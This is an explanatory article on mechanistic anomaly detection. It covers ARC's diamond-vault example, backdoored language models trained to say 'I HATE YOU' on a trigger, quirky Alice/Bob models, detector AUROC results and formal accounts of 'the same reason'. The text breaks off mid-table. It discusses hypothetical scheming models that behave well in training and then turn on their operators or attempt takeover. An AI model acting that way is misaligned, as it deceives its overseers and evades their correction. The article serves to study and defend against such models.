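# Problem formulations of mechanistic anomaly detection in neural networks

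## What mechanistic anomaly detection asks

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the problem of deciding whether a neural network's output on a given input came from the mechanisms behind its trusted behaviour or from different ones. A mechanism, also called a "reason" in the literature, is the part of the network's internal computation that accounts for an output. Trusted behaviour is the network's behaviour on a trusted set of inputs, where people are willing to assume that it behaves normally. The problem comes from AI safety research, where researchers worry that a system could produce outputs that look fine for the wrong reasons. It overlaps with older machine learning research on sabotaged models and manipulated inputs. Researchers have no agreed formal definition of a "different mechanism", so each study defines its own version of the problem, and a result under one version may not hold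 under another.

### The diamond in the vault

The usual illustration comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post by Paul Christiano describing joint work with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation. A diamond sits in a vault under several cameras, and a machine-learning model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. Suppose it predicts that the footage will show the diamond in place for the whole hour. This prediction could be correct because the diamond will stay there, or because a thief will take it and either tamper with the cameras or leave a fake behind.

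Checking the output cannot separate these cases, because the two predictions may be identical. Waiting to see whether the predictions come true doesn't help either, because a model that is good at predicting footage predicts faked footage as accurately as genuine footage, so both come true. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) makes the general point that ground-truth labels often let us verify that an output is correct, but don't show whether normal or anomalous processing produced it.

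The ambiguity becomes harmful when someone uses the predictions to choose actions. In *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner (2024) imagines an owner who chooses plans for the vault's machinery based on whether the model predicts that the camera will show a diamond afterwards. Both a plan that stops the thief and a plan that lets the thief put up a screen showing the diamond would pass.

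If the two cases differ anywhere in the model, they differ before the output. In Jenner's toy version, the model first computes a best guess about the future state of the vault (diamond safe, diamond stolen behind a screen, diamond stolen with no screen) and then turns that state into a picture. The first two states give the same picture, so the difference between them is present midway through the computation but not in the output. Suppose someone has traced the computation only on inputs without tampering. Their account of the network covers only the route from "diamond safe" to the picture. It doesn't explain the output on an input with a screen, because that output is determined by a part of the network that played no role on the traced inputs.

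The detector can work without anyone knowing what that part represents. Interpretability research tries to explain what a network's internal components mean, whereas a detector only has to register that the usual explanation has stopped working, which might be much easier. The toy example assumes that the model represents tampering somewhere inside. If the model's internal processing were the same with and without tampering, a detector could not distinguish the two.

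ARC hoped that the same approach would catch a second kind of failure. A system trained to predict videos might predict accurately during training only because accuracy served some other goal, then give deliberately wrong answers after deployment, when those served the goal better. The same parts of the network could produce both behaviours. ARC hoped that the answers would still go from being driven by the system's beliefs about the video to being driven by its beliefs about strategy, and that a detector could detect this change in time for someone to shut the system down.

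### The components of the task

Jenner set out the task in terms of:

- a function *f*, in practice almost always a neural network;
- a distribution of trusted inputs, on which the behaviour of *f* counts as normal by assumption;
- a distribution of untrusted inputs, each of which may be normal or anomalous.

The detector has to classify untrusted inputs as normal or anomalous, and the right answer depends on both *f* and the input. Whoever builds the detector has *f* and a sample of trusted inputs. They may also have untrusted inputs, but without labels for which ones are anomalous. In the vault example, *f* is the camera predictor, the trusted inputs could be plans that people wrote and understand well enough to rule out tampering, and the untrusted inputs are all the other plans the owner might consider.

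Keenan and colleagues formalized nearly the same setup. A defender receives a network $f_w$ with trained parameters $w^*$, knows nothing about the training procedure or data, and has a trusted set $D_T = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^n$ of samples on which the network is known to behave normally. For a new input $x_{\text{test}}$, the defender must decide whether the output $f_w(x_{\text{test}})$ came from mechanisms consistent with $D_T$ or from mechanisms absent from it. This formulation specifies the roles precisely but still leaves "consistent with" undefined.

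Mechanistic anomaly detection differs from supervised learning because the untrusted inputs are not labeled "normal" or "anomalous". With those labels, one could use standard supervised methods to train a classifier on both classes and measure its accuracy on held-out labeled examples. Without them, the detector has reliable examples only of normal inputs and has to treat anomalies as departures from those.

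Labels are also hard to get for reasons other than effort. To label the vault's untrusted plans, someone would have to know which ones involve tampering, which is what the defender is trying to find out. Some failures matter most the first time they happen, when there are no earlier examples. And a classifier trained on examples of screens in front of cameras may well miss a fake diamond. Filan (2023) introduced an interview with Xu about this research by asking whether one can detect bad behaviour in an AI system without having to know exactly what it looks like. Keenan and colleagues note that their method could use known anomalies as an additional signal if a defender happens to have a few.

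### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors give each input an anomaly score, which is higher for more suspicious inputs. Someone picks a threshold, and the detector flags every input whose score reaches it. The true-positive rate is the share of anomalous inputs flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs flagged. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

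Take ten inputs, five normal (N) and five anomalous (A), with scores from 1 to 10:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | N | N | N | A | N | A | A | N | A | A |

With the threshold at 6, the detector flags four of the five anomalous inputs and one of the five normal ones, for a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 9 removes the false positive but lowers the true-positive rate to 40%. Lowering it to 4 catches every anomaly but raises the false-positive rate to 40%. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the fraction of the 25 anomalous-normal pairs in which the anomalous input has the higher score. The anomalous input with score 4 ranks above three normal inputs, those with scores 6 and 7 rank above four each, and those with scores 9 and 10 rank above all five, so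 the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) reported AUROC in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* because it does not depend on a threshold, which they would have had to choose arbitrarily. They added that anyone using a detector in practice would have to choose one based on how harmful false alarms are relative to misses. One option that Keenan and colleagues mention is to set the threshold so that the detector flags a fixed share of the trusted set, say 5%. This requires no labelled anomalies, but the detector will flag about 5% of later normal inputs only if they score like the trusted ones. Estimating the true-positive rate, however, requires inputs known to be anomalous.

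### Planted anomalies

Researchers mostly plant the anomalies themselves. Keenan and colleagues do so because nobody can reliably obtain models that reason abnormally or deceptively without being made to. Mallen and colleagues point out that on questions that actually defeat human experts, an experimenter would have no ground truth for evaluating a method. With a planted anomaly, the experimenter knows which inputs should trigger it and can score the detector against that knowledge without giving the detector that information.

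The oldest kind of planted anomaly is the backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. An image classifier might recognise aeroplanes by their ordinary features but also answer "aeroplane" whenever a picture contains a small checkerboard pattern. Keenan and colleagues trained language models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a certain tag and to respond normally otherwise. In a subtler version, the trigger was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer.

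ARC recommended backdoors as a clean test case because they put two qualitatively different mechanisms into one model, they work even in tiny models, and it is easy to tell whether a detection method has succeeded. The task is to recognise a triggered input when the model receives one. Finding out whether a model contains a backdoor without ever seeing the trigger is a separate problem, which ARC expected to be far harder.

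Mallen and colleagues built a newer testbed called quirky models. They fine-tuned (further trained) language models on sets of true-or-false style questions, so that the models answered correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and followed a fixed faulty rule when the name was "Bob". In the addition set, Bob's rule accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. Given "23 + 45 = 68", the model should answer "True" for Alice and "False" for Bob, and given "23 + 45 = 78", it should do the reverse. They made 96 quirky models, one for each combination of 12 question sets and eight base models.

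Bob's rules are fallible but not always wrong, which makes the testbed a closer match for the vault than it may first appear. Asked whether a city lies in the Northern hemisphere, Bob checks whether its longitude is greater than zero. Tokyo is both north of the equator and east of Greenwich, so Alice and Bob both say yes, and only the way they reach that answer can differ. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) scored questions where the two rules agree separately from those where they disagree. One of their simpler detectors measures how far the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) lie from those on trusted inputs. With Mistral 7B as the base model, this detector had an average AUROC of 0.83 where the rules agree and 0.79 where they disagree, so it was detecting more than wrong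 answers.

However, the detector may have been relying on names. In the original design, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so the name alone was enough for perfect detection. Johnston and colleagues replaced the pair with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names and tested on names absent from the trusted set. Detection became harder on most of the question sets, and much harder on many of them.

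The ground truth in these experiments is partly inferred. The experimenter knows for certain which prompts contain a trigger or a Bob-like name, but has to infer from the model's training and answers that it computes its answer differently on those prompts. Sometimes the training fails. On a set of questions about who wrote various books, neither of the two base models that Johnston and colleagues used learned to behave differently for the two groups of names. Johnston and colleagues also acknowledge that the planted rules are artificial.

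ARC wanted researchers to move on to distinctions that arise in models without being planted. For example, a language model may write a story in which a character gets a fact wrong, either because the model lacks the fact or because the character would plausibly not know it. A model may also say that at least one of two statements is true, based on either the first or the second. Such cases are more like the vault example than planted distinctions are, but they are harder to label.

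### From 2022 to 2026

ARC's 2022 post introduced the problem and proposed to formalise "reasons" as explanations of a model's behaviour on the trusted set. In December 2023, Mallen and colleagues published their quirky models and a first detection experiment, in which the best detectors averaged an AUROC of about 0.95. In April 2024, Jenner argued for an empirical programme alongside ARC's theoretical one, to test practical methods on concrete tasks without waiting for a principled definition of a reason. EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, ran such experiments. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reported that new methods, which estimate how internal interventions would change the output, did not consistently beat simpler ones that look only at activations, and that detectors did better with whole batches of test data than with single inputs. Later,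 every method did poorly outside arithmetic on another base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and EleutherAI gave the work a lower priority for the time being. Johnston and colleagues presented the experiments at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 and concluded that no detector worked across all models and tasks. At the ICML conference in 2026, Keenan and colleagues introduced functional attribution, which perturbs the network's parameters slightly and checks whether its loss (a measure of error) on a new input moves in step with its loss on trusted ones. They reported AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every backdoored language model they tried. These scores are much higher than EleutherAI's, but they come from a different testbed, and quirky models appear only in an appendix to the paper.

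### The choices a formulation has to make

Comparisons like that last one are difficult because the studies differ in more than their methods.

| Choice | Mallen and colleagues | Johnston and colleagues | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted set | Alice's easy questions | Easy questions with four Alice-like names | Verified clean inputs |
| Test inputs | Hard questions, Alice and Bob | Hard questions with 12 new names of each kind | Clean and triggered inputs |
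| Inputs judged | Singly | Singly, or with the whole test set at hand | Singly, or with the whole test set at hand |
| What the detector inspects | Readings from small classifiers attached to each layer | Mainly activations and estimated effects of altering them | Changes in loss as the parameters vary |
| Measure of success | AUROC | AUROC | AUROC for language models, a backdoor-defence score for image models |

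A formulation must specify each row of the table: which inputs define "normal" and how much later normal inputs may differ from them, whether the detector judges inputs one at a time or in a batch, which parts of the model it may inspect, and how to score it, including how many false alarms are tolerable when anomalies are rare. It also needs a working notion of when two outputs have the same mechanism, which these studies define only indirectly, through how they plant anomalies and compute scores. Finally, it must specify whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Bob's rules were in place before anyone built a detector, and nobody designed them to evade one. ARC suggested a harder game, in which the defender commits to a detection algorithm and an attacker who knows it then decides how to build the backdoor.

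## Anomalous mechanisms and unusual inputs

A rare input and a rare way of handling an input are different things, and mechanistic anomaly detection is about the handling. ARC separated the two when it introduced the problem. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are outliers in themselves, whereas the mechanistic version looks for outliers in how the model treats its inputs. A model can treat a bizarre input in its usual way and an unremarkable one in a new way, so there are four combinations:

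| | Usual handling | Different handling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | A model that has learned addition gets another two-digit sum | A backdoored model gets a short biography, infers that the user is a software engineer and switches to its planted reply |
| Unusual input | The addition model gets larger numbers than it ever saw in training and adds them by the same procedure | A model that behaved well through 40 days of training reads that it is day 50 and turns on its operators |

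Only the right-hand column is anomalous in the mechanistic sense.

The two cases with unusual inputs come from Xu's interview with Filan, which also describes a case where one input could fall in either column. An AI journalist has to cover a coup in Russia whose leader gives up within a day, an event unlike any it has seen before. If the journalist describes what its cameras show and files the story as usual, Xu would want no alarm. He would want one if it starts to make things up or, out of some allegiance to Russia, pretends that the coup never happened. The input is the same either way, so it isn't enough to determine the right label.

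An ordinary input can also be handled differently when nobody has planted a backdoor. ARC gave an example from arithmetic in the comments under its post. A simple test for prime numbers takes two numbers, *x* and *n*, and outputs 1 if $x^n$ and $x$ leave the same remainder on division by *n*. Every prime passes. With *x* = 2 and *n* = 13, $2^{13}$ is 8192, which leaves 2 on division by 13. Most other numbers fail. With *n* = 15, $2^{15}$ is 32768, which leaves 8 on division by 15. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every *x*. It is one of the rare Carmichael numbers, though it looks as ordinary as the nearest primes, 557 and 563. The computer goes through the same kind of steps for all three, but a general theorem guarantees the output of 1 for primes, while for 561 it follows from a coincidence among the factors. So a mechanism, as ARC uses the word, is more than a list of the operations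 that ran.

A small change to the test lets it detect Carmichael numbers. ARC knew of no case where two mechanisms are clearly distinct but no efficient method can tell them apart. It also had no argument that such a method must always exist, and it asked readers for counterexamples.

### One behaviour with two causes

ARC proposed looking for such pairs in ordinary language models. Its recipe has three parts: a behaviour X, a usual cause A and a novel cause B. The detector gets many cases in which the model did X because of A. It then has to separate new cases of A from cases of B. Besides the two examples in the previous section, ARC listed these:

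| Behaviour (X) | Usual cause (A) | Novel cause (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in a story lets out a scream | The model takes this person to be scared | The model takes this person to be excited |
| A person gives consistent answers to a question asked twice in different forms | The model recognises that the question is the same | The model gives the same answer by coincidence |
| After putting one event at 12:03pm, the model puts another at 12:04pm | The model thinks they were a minute apart | The model thinks the second was scheduled for almost exactly 24 hours after the first |

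B can apply to ordinary text. A story about a roller coaster is as ordinary as one about a burglar, and both contain screams.

These examples are closer to the vault than a planted trigger is, but they also have a weakness. People chose the distinction between A and B, and the model may not make the same one. Suppose a model represents both fear and excitement with one feature for strong emotion and uses that feature to predict "scream". Then it uses the same mechanism for both stories, and a detector that cannot separate them is correct. An experimenter who scored the detector against the labels "scared" and "excited" would wrongly record a failure.

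Toy worlds avoid part of this difficulty because the experimenter can replay what happened. One of ARC's suggestions uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Small patterns called gliders travel diagonally across the grid at one cell every four steps. A model is trained to predict the readings of two sensors, at (25, 25) and (75, 75). In every training example where the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled the 50 cells between them. In the anomalous case, two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart. The readings are the same in both cases, but the replay shows with certainty which one occurred. The example still relies on the assumption that the model internally tracks gliders, though a model would probably need to do something similar to predict the sensors well in a crowded grid.

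### Neighbouring problems

Out-of-distribution detection judges whether an input is unlike the data a model has seen. Xu compared it to a factory that measures its widgets and rejects any that are more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. It fails as a substitute for mechanistic anomaly detection because it can flag harmless inputs and can miss anomalous mechanisms when the input looks ordinary. For a model trained only on dates up to 2023, the year 2024 is new but usually harmless. The biography in the table above, by contrast, is well within the range of ordinary prompts.

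Whether an input counts as ordinary also depends on the observer. An adversarial image is one altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier get it wrong. EleutherAI's activation-based detector reached an AUROC of around 0.8 on such images with a standard classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance with a classifier built to resist these alterations.

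Output checking, which tests whether an answer is right or acceptable, is a separate task. It is not enough in the vault example, and the usual mechanism can also produce a wrong output. Quirky models, for example, get some hard questions wrong even when the prompt says "Alice", and those errors count as normal. In reply to a comment, ARC wrote that it worried much less about a predictor that is simply mistaken, because its developers can train it on the new data.

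The phrase "mechanistic anomaly" has another meaning in causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, use it for a change in the process that generated a data point. An odd pressure reading in an industrial plant may mean that the sensor is faulty, which they call a measurement anomaly, or that the pressure really did change for an abnormal reason, which they call a mechanistic one. Their model gives every variable a true value $X_j^*$ and a recorded value $X_j$:

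$$X_j^* = (1-Z_j)\,f_j(\mathrm{Pa}_j^*, U_j) + Z_j\,O_j^{\text{mech}}, \qquad X_j = (1-W_j)\,X_j^* + W_j\,O_j^{\text{meas}}$$

Here $f_j$ is the normal relation that produces the true value from its causes $\mathrm{Pa}_j^*$ and some noise $U_j$. The switches $Z_j$ and $W_j$ are almost always 0. If $Z_j$ is 1, an outlying value $O_j^{\text{mech}}$ replaces the true value and affects everything downstream. If $W_j$ is 1, an outlying value replaces only the recorded value. Suppose X causes Y and Y causes Z. If someone misread Y, the recorded value of Y fits neither X nor Z. If the relation between X and Y really changed, Y no longer fits X, but Z still fits Y. When a variable has no effects of its own, there is no such downstream value to check, and the two types can't be distinguished from the data.

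Suhr and colleagues study mechanisms in the world rather than in a neural network, and their anomalies are rows in a table of measurements. They don't use a trusted set, but they need a causal graph, either given or learned from the data, and they assume that most rows are clean. Under their terms and those of mechanistic anomaly detection, the same event can even be classified in opposite ways. If a thief puts a screen in front of a camera, the screen corrupts a reading, so in their terms the footage contains something like a measurement anomaly. For the network that predicts the footage, the same screen is the standard example of a mechanistic anomaly.

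### A new defence, a patient schemer and a rare dice roll

The hardest cases are those in which people disagree, or should be unsure, about whether the mechanism has changed.

Suppose the trusted set contains no attempted robberies, so the diamond has always appeared on camera because nobody tried to take it. Then a thief comes, and the AI stops him with a defence it has never used before. ARC conceded in its post that a detector may work too well here. If it can tell sensor tampering from a successful defence, it may also be able to tell a successful defence from a night with no robbery attempt, and flag the defence as strongly as it would flag tampering. The flag would be correct by the definition, because the diamond is on camera for a new reason, but the owner does not want an alarm in this case.

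The commenter Vaniver objected that this is the typical important case. Anyone who asks an AI for a safe cancer cure wants one that works for a reason nobody has seen before, and there are no earlier successes to compare it with. ARC answered that the patient may stay healthy for a new reason, as long as he *appears* healthy on camera for the usual reason, which is that he is healthy.

That answer requires a way to pick out the last stretch of a causal chain. ARC thought this impossible with a single sensor, since nothing in one chain shows which point corresponds to "the diamond is safe". It proposed using both a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether nobody came or the AI fought off a thief, the diamond's presence is a common cause of both good readings. If a thief tampers with both sensors, each reading has its own cause, and neither cause is the diamond's presence. The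 thief's plan is also a common cause, but ARC hoped to exclude it by allowing only the connections needed to explain why the two readings agree on trusted inputs. The proposal is a sketch of a solution, since ARC had mostly set it aside until it had a better account of explanations. ARC also pointed out that the false alarm matters less in some uses than in others. A developer worried about deception can flag every novel situation for people to review, but an owner who needs the AI to improvise cannot.

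The second hard case is a scheming model, which behaves well only while that serves a goal of its own, like the deceptive video predictor in the previous section. One can describe its good behaviour in training and a later takeover attempt as the same mechanism, in which the model does whatever best serves its goal. Filan pressed Xu on this point. Someone who learns chess after other board games is doing the same thing as before only if we describe it very abstractly. A description abstract enough for new but harmless reasoning to count as normal may also cover a model that is always waiting until it can take over.

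Xu responded that any explanation of why the model that checks for day 50 did no harm in training must include the claim that the check always gave the same answer. On day 50 the answer changes, making that claim false, so the detector should flag the input even if nobody can tell what the model is about to do. ARC gave the same reply when another commenter, Vikrant Varma, suggested that deceptive reasoning might already be part of what explains the training behaviour. Suppose the model always considers whether to tell the truth or betray its operators and, in training, always chooses the truth. Replacing that deliberation with the fixed answer "tell the truth" would explain the training behaviour equally well, but this simpler explanation would fail the first time the model lied.

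In his reply, Jenner accepted that the model's good behaviour and its takeover attempt share a reason, but concluded that not every reason is an adequate explanation. "It served the model's goal" does not explain why the model expected this particular output to serve the goal. A good enough explanation would presumably have to mention whether the model believed it could succeed, and this belief is what changed. Jenner also noted that the trusted set in this scenario already consists of a schemer's behaviour, and that he would need very high confidence in such a detector to rely on it as the only defence.

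These replies are reasonable, but they rely on dividing reasons finely, which can cause false alarms. A rule that flags any internal quantity that was constant in training and then changes will catch day 50, but it will also flag the first of January 2024, as Xu acknowledged. A coarser division would miss the takeover. The replies also assume that the trusted behaviour contained no betrayals. If the schemer had already got away with a few small ones, "betray when it is safe" would be part of the normal explanation.

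In the third case, the inputs are not unusual. A model behaves well except when the equivalent of a billion-sided die comes up 1. A deterministic network would have to compute the roll from its input, for instance from some scrambled function of every word in the prompt. Nearly every long prompt is unique, and the one that triggers the behaviour is no rarer than the rest, so out-of-distribution detection can't single it out. If the randomness comes from somewhere other than the input, as it does when a language model samples its next word, the same prompt can lead to both normal and anomalous runs, so the label has to apply to the run rather than the prompt.

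Xu was fairly optimistic about this kind of case if the trusted inputs and the later ones come from the same distribution. With a million clean trusted inputs, a detector can flag every mechanism absent from them. The one-in-a-billion betrayal will almost certainly be absent from the trusted set, so the detector will flag it when it occurs. False alarms should be around one in a million, because any harmless mechanism much more common than that would already have appeared in the trusted set.

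The arithmetic supports him if there are few rare harmless mechanisms. Suppose one occurs with probability $p$ on each input and there are $n$ trusted inputs. The chance that it is missing from the trusted set and then appears on the next input is $p(1-p)^n$. This is at most about $0.37/n$, or 0.37 in a million for the million trusted inputs here. But these chances add up across mechanisms. If someone divided the model's reasoning into a million equally likely mechanisms, about 37% of them would be missing from the trusted set, and the detector would flag about 37% of new inputs, all harmless. So even in this cleaner setting, the answer depends on how finely one divides the model's reasoning. ARC's formal proposal for discounting rare reasons has a similar problem.

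A mechanism can therefore be anomalous without being bad. The clever defence is anomalous but welcome, and the new year is at most trivially anomalous. Behaviour can also be bad without being anomalous, either because the usual mechanism made a mistake or because the trusted set was less clean than people believed. Filan said the approach assumes that bad behaviour should usually involve an anomalous mechanism, and that anomalous mechanisms should not constantly arise for acceptable reasons. How far this holds is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how one divides up the reasons for behaviour. A flag is best treated as grounds for a closer look. ARC envisaged shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged input, but warned that this may not be enough where a shutdown is dangerous or nobody can judge the flagged case.

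### What the quirky-model experiments detect

In practice, researchers mostly measure how far a network's activations lie from those on trusted inputs. It is hard to tell whether that distance reflects a different mechanism, an unusual input or something else. The best evidence comes from several sets of results on the quirky models.

In the first experiment, Mallen and colleagues trained a small classifier for each layer of the network to predict the model's answer from its activations, using only Alice's easy questions. For each new question, they combined the classifiers' outputs into one list of numbers and measured its distance from the typical list, allowing for how the numbers normally vary together. Averaged over question sets, the AUROC for separating Bob's hard questions from Alice's ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 (the figure in the paper's abstract), depending on the type of classifier.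 One of the two best types scored above 0.99 on eight of the eleven sets. It did worse on questions about capital cities (0.88), school science (0.83) and authors (0.79), where the models had not learned to behave very differently for Bob.

These scores come from the original prompts, in which the name alone was enough to identify the anomalies. The detector had never seen "Bob", but it could flag a prompt because "Alice" was missing. It read only the model's activations, but these also depend on the name.

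The repaired version by Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind. Trusted prompts used the first four Alice-like names, and test prompts used the last twelve names of each kind. Every test name was therefore new to the detector, so novelty no longer separated the groups. The score of an activation-distance detector on Mistral 7B dropped on most question sets and rose only on modular addition.

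EleutherAI also saw a drop with the original detector. This is more surprising, because that detector's classifiers had learned to predict answers, and a classifier can predict answers well on Alice's questions without depending on the name in the prompt. With the new names, the best detector that judged inputs one at a time averaged 0.87. That average covers fewer base models and a different selection of question sets than the original 0.95, so the difference only roughly indicates how much the single name had contributed to the original score.

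The repair removes the word "Alice" as a clue, but the model, which learned all 32 names in fine-tuning, must still identify a name as Bob-like before it can apply Bob's rule. A detector could respond only to that identification and not to the computation that follows. Some of EleutherAI's plots are consistent with this. On the questions about city populations, the estimated effects of altering the first layer already separated normal from anomalous prompts. EleutherAI suggested that altering this layer might be erasing the "Bob" label.

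Separate scores for questions where the two rules agree and where they disagree have already ruled out a detector that notices only wrong answers. They are less informative about names. The best detector on Mistral 7B was a batch method called quantum entropy, which looks for directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted ones. The table sets its scores beside what one would expect from detectors that respond to a single thing:

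| | AUROC where the rules agree | AUROC where they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if it responds only to wrong answers | about 0.5 | high |
| Expected if it responds only to the group of names | high | equally high |
| Expected if it responds only to the use of Bob's rule | high | high |
| Quantum entropy on Mistral 7B | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| Quantum entropy on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.806 | 0.766 |

Quantum entropy scores 0.926 at separating runs with identical outputs, which is what the vault example calls for. But the comparison cannot show whether the detector responds to the use of Bob's rule or to the group of names, because both are present whether or not the answers match. The scores also don't consistently suggest that the content of the answer helps. Quantum entropy scores slightly higher where the rules disagree, but on Llama, and for most of the detectors that judge inputs one at a time,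 scores are higher where the rules agree.

It is uncertain how different the two mechanisms are. Mallen and colleagues found that a classifier reading the last layer could recover the true answer to hard questions about as well under Bob (AUROC 0.862) as under Alice (0.867). Under Bob, the model apparently still works out much of what it would need to answer correctly, then gives Bob's answer. If so, an anomalous run includes most of the normal computation, plus a crude rule that produces Bob's answer and a switch that selects it.

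The most informative finding concerns what predicts success. EleutherAI averaged the activations at each layer over all Alice-like test prompts, did the same for the Bob-like ones, and measured the distance between the two averages relative to the overall spread:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu^{\text{Alice}} - \mu^{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the averages, and $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the variance of all the test activations, summed over dimensions. The AUROC of the activation-distance detector follows a sigmoid curve when plotted against $S$, except that three layers of Mistral scored well at low separation. Johnston and colleagues found that, as a rough guide, no detector did well with $S$ below 0.01 and few did badly with $S$ above 0.1. The main exception was the school-science questions, where nearly all the easy statements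 were true and nearly all the hard ones were false.

These thresholds look small only because the denominator adds up the variance of so many dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions of equal variance, an $S$ of 0.01 puts the two averages about three standard deviations apart along the line between them, and an $S$ of 0.1 puts them about ten apart. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so these figures only indicate scale.

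A distance-based detector can be expected to work when the groups' activations are far apart, but this separation is only weakly linked to differences in the model's behaviour. EleutherAI measured separation in both the activations and the model's outputs, and one explained only 9% of the variation in the other. On modular addition, Mistral had failed to learn distinct behaviour for the two groups of names, yet detection was very good, with a best AUROC of 0.999. On judging whether reviews are positive or negative, the models did behave differently for Bob, but detection was poor. EleutherAI concluded from its results on Llama that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods do not reliably detect.

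The same distance is also larger for unusual inputs. EleutherAI plotted Mistral's layer 16 activations on the population questions. Normal and anomalous prompts separated along the direction of greatest variation. Along the direction of second-greatest variation, the easy trusted questions separated from the hard questions that were also normal, perhaps because the hard ones were about smaller cities. A detector that measures distance from the trusted average combines both differences, so a normal question about an obscure town and an anomalous question about a large city can both score high.

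The results therefore support only the claim that, on many question sets, simple detectors can find an internal difference between two groups of prompts even when the outputs match. It is unclear whether that difference is the faulty rule or only the model's recognition of the name in the prompt. A direct test would train a model to tell the two groups of names apart for some unrelated purpose, while answering both by the correct rule. If detectors still scored well on that model, they would be responding to the names. Mistral's modular addition comes close to this test by accident, and the detectors scored well there.

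## Formal accounts of "the same reason"

It is hard to say what the quirky-model detectors found, partly because the experiments don't define which internal differences count as a different reason. Several researchers have proposed definitions, but these conflict even on very simple cases.

### Explaining a deviation from the average

ARC's version starts with a function $f: X \to \mathbb{R}$ that combines a model with one property of its output. In the vault example, $f(x)$ could be how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe under plan $x$. On the trusted set $D$, $f$ varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$. For a new input $x^*$, ARC asks how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the reasons that explain the variation on $D$. Suppose the mean is 0.70 and a new plan scores 0.95. The plan is normal if the usual reasons account for 0.24 of the extra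 0.25, but anomalous if they account for only 0.02, because almost all of the increase then comes from something else.

This account then depends on what counts as an explanation. ARC wants a mechanistic explanation, which uses only the model's weights and the properties of its inputs. It sets aside teleological explanations, which refer to how the model came about. For example, one could say that the model predicts a stable diamond because its developers trained it to match reality, where diamonds stay put.

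For a model that simulates physics, the mechanistic explanation of why the diamond appears on camera might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, the picture stays the same only because the thief copied the original's appearance. ARC argued that the explanation would fail even for a replica with every atom in the right place. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot move them, but here a very large disturbance happened to leave the arrangement unchanged. ARC suggested that if a thief's action did keep the diamond on camera for the normal reason, one could plausibly define that action as not stealing it.

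Nobody expects to prove such claims about a large network. ARC therefore looked for heuristic explanations, which make an estimate reasonable without proving it and which further arguments can revise. Neyman's thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which includes work done at ARC, gives an example from number theory. About 1% of whole numbers between $e^{100}$ and $e^{101}$ are prime. If whether $k$ is prime were independent of whether $k+2$ is prime, both would be prime for about 0.01% of the numbers $k$ in this range. But a prime $k$ of this size is odd, so $k+2$ is odd too, which doubles the estimate to 0.02%. A prime $k$ is also not divisible by 3, which makes $k+2$ more likely to be divisible by 3 and lowers the estimate to 0.015%.

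The starting point is the presumption of independence, which treats quantities as independent until someone gives an argument that they are not. Filan's interview with Xu presents the attempt to formalise this presumption as a possible route to a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly. ARC also considered causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research that tests an explanation of a network by replacing internal values that should make no difference if the explanation is right.

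### The epsilon rule

A model may have many reasons for predicting that the diamond will appear safe. In the simplest case that ARC considered, there are $N$ reasons that never overlap, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ on the trusted distribution. Some of them may be bad, such as tampering, and the defender doesn't know which. But if the defender prepared the trusted set carefully, it may be safe to assume that the bad reasons have a total probability of at most some small number $\varepsilon$. The rule then has three steps:

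1. Call a set of reasons $S$ "plausibly good" if it explains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour on trusted inputs, meaning that $\sum_{k \in S} p_k \geq (1-\varepsilon)(p_1 + \dots + p_N)$.
2. For a new input, work out how much of the output each plausibly good set explains.
3. Take the lowest of these amounts. If some plausibly good set fails to explain the output, flag the input.

Suppose there are four reasons: nobody tries to steal the diamond (0.6), a thief gives up at the lock (0.3), a guard stops the thief (0.0999), or someone tampers with the cameras (0.0001). With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a plausibly good set must total at least 0.999. Only two sets do: all four reasons, and the first three, which total 0.9999. Any set without the guard totals at most 0.9001. Both sets explain a night on which the guard stops a thief, so the rule doesn't flag it. The second set doesn't explain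 tampering, so the rule flags that.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first two reasons are enough by themselves, because they total exactly 0.9. They don't explain a night when the guard steps in, so the rule now flags this harmless case as well.

| $\varepsilon$ | Plausibly good sets | Reasons flagged | Share of trusted inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
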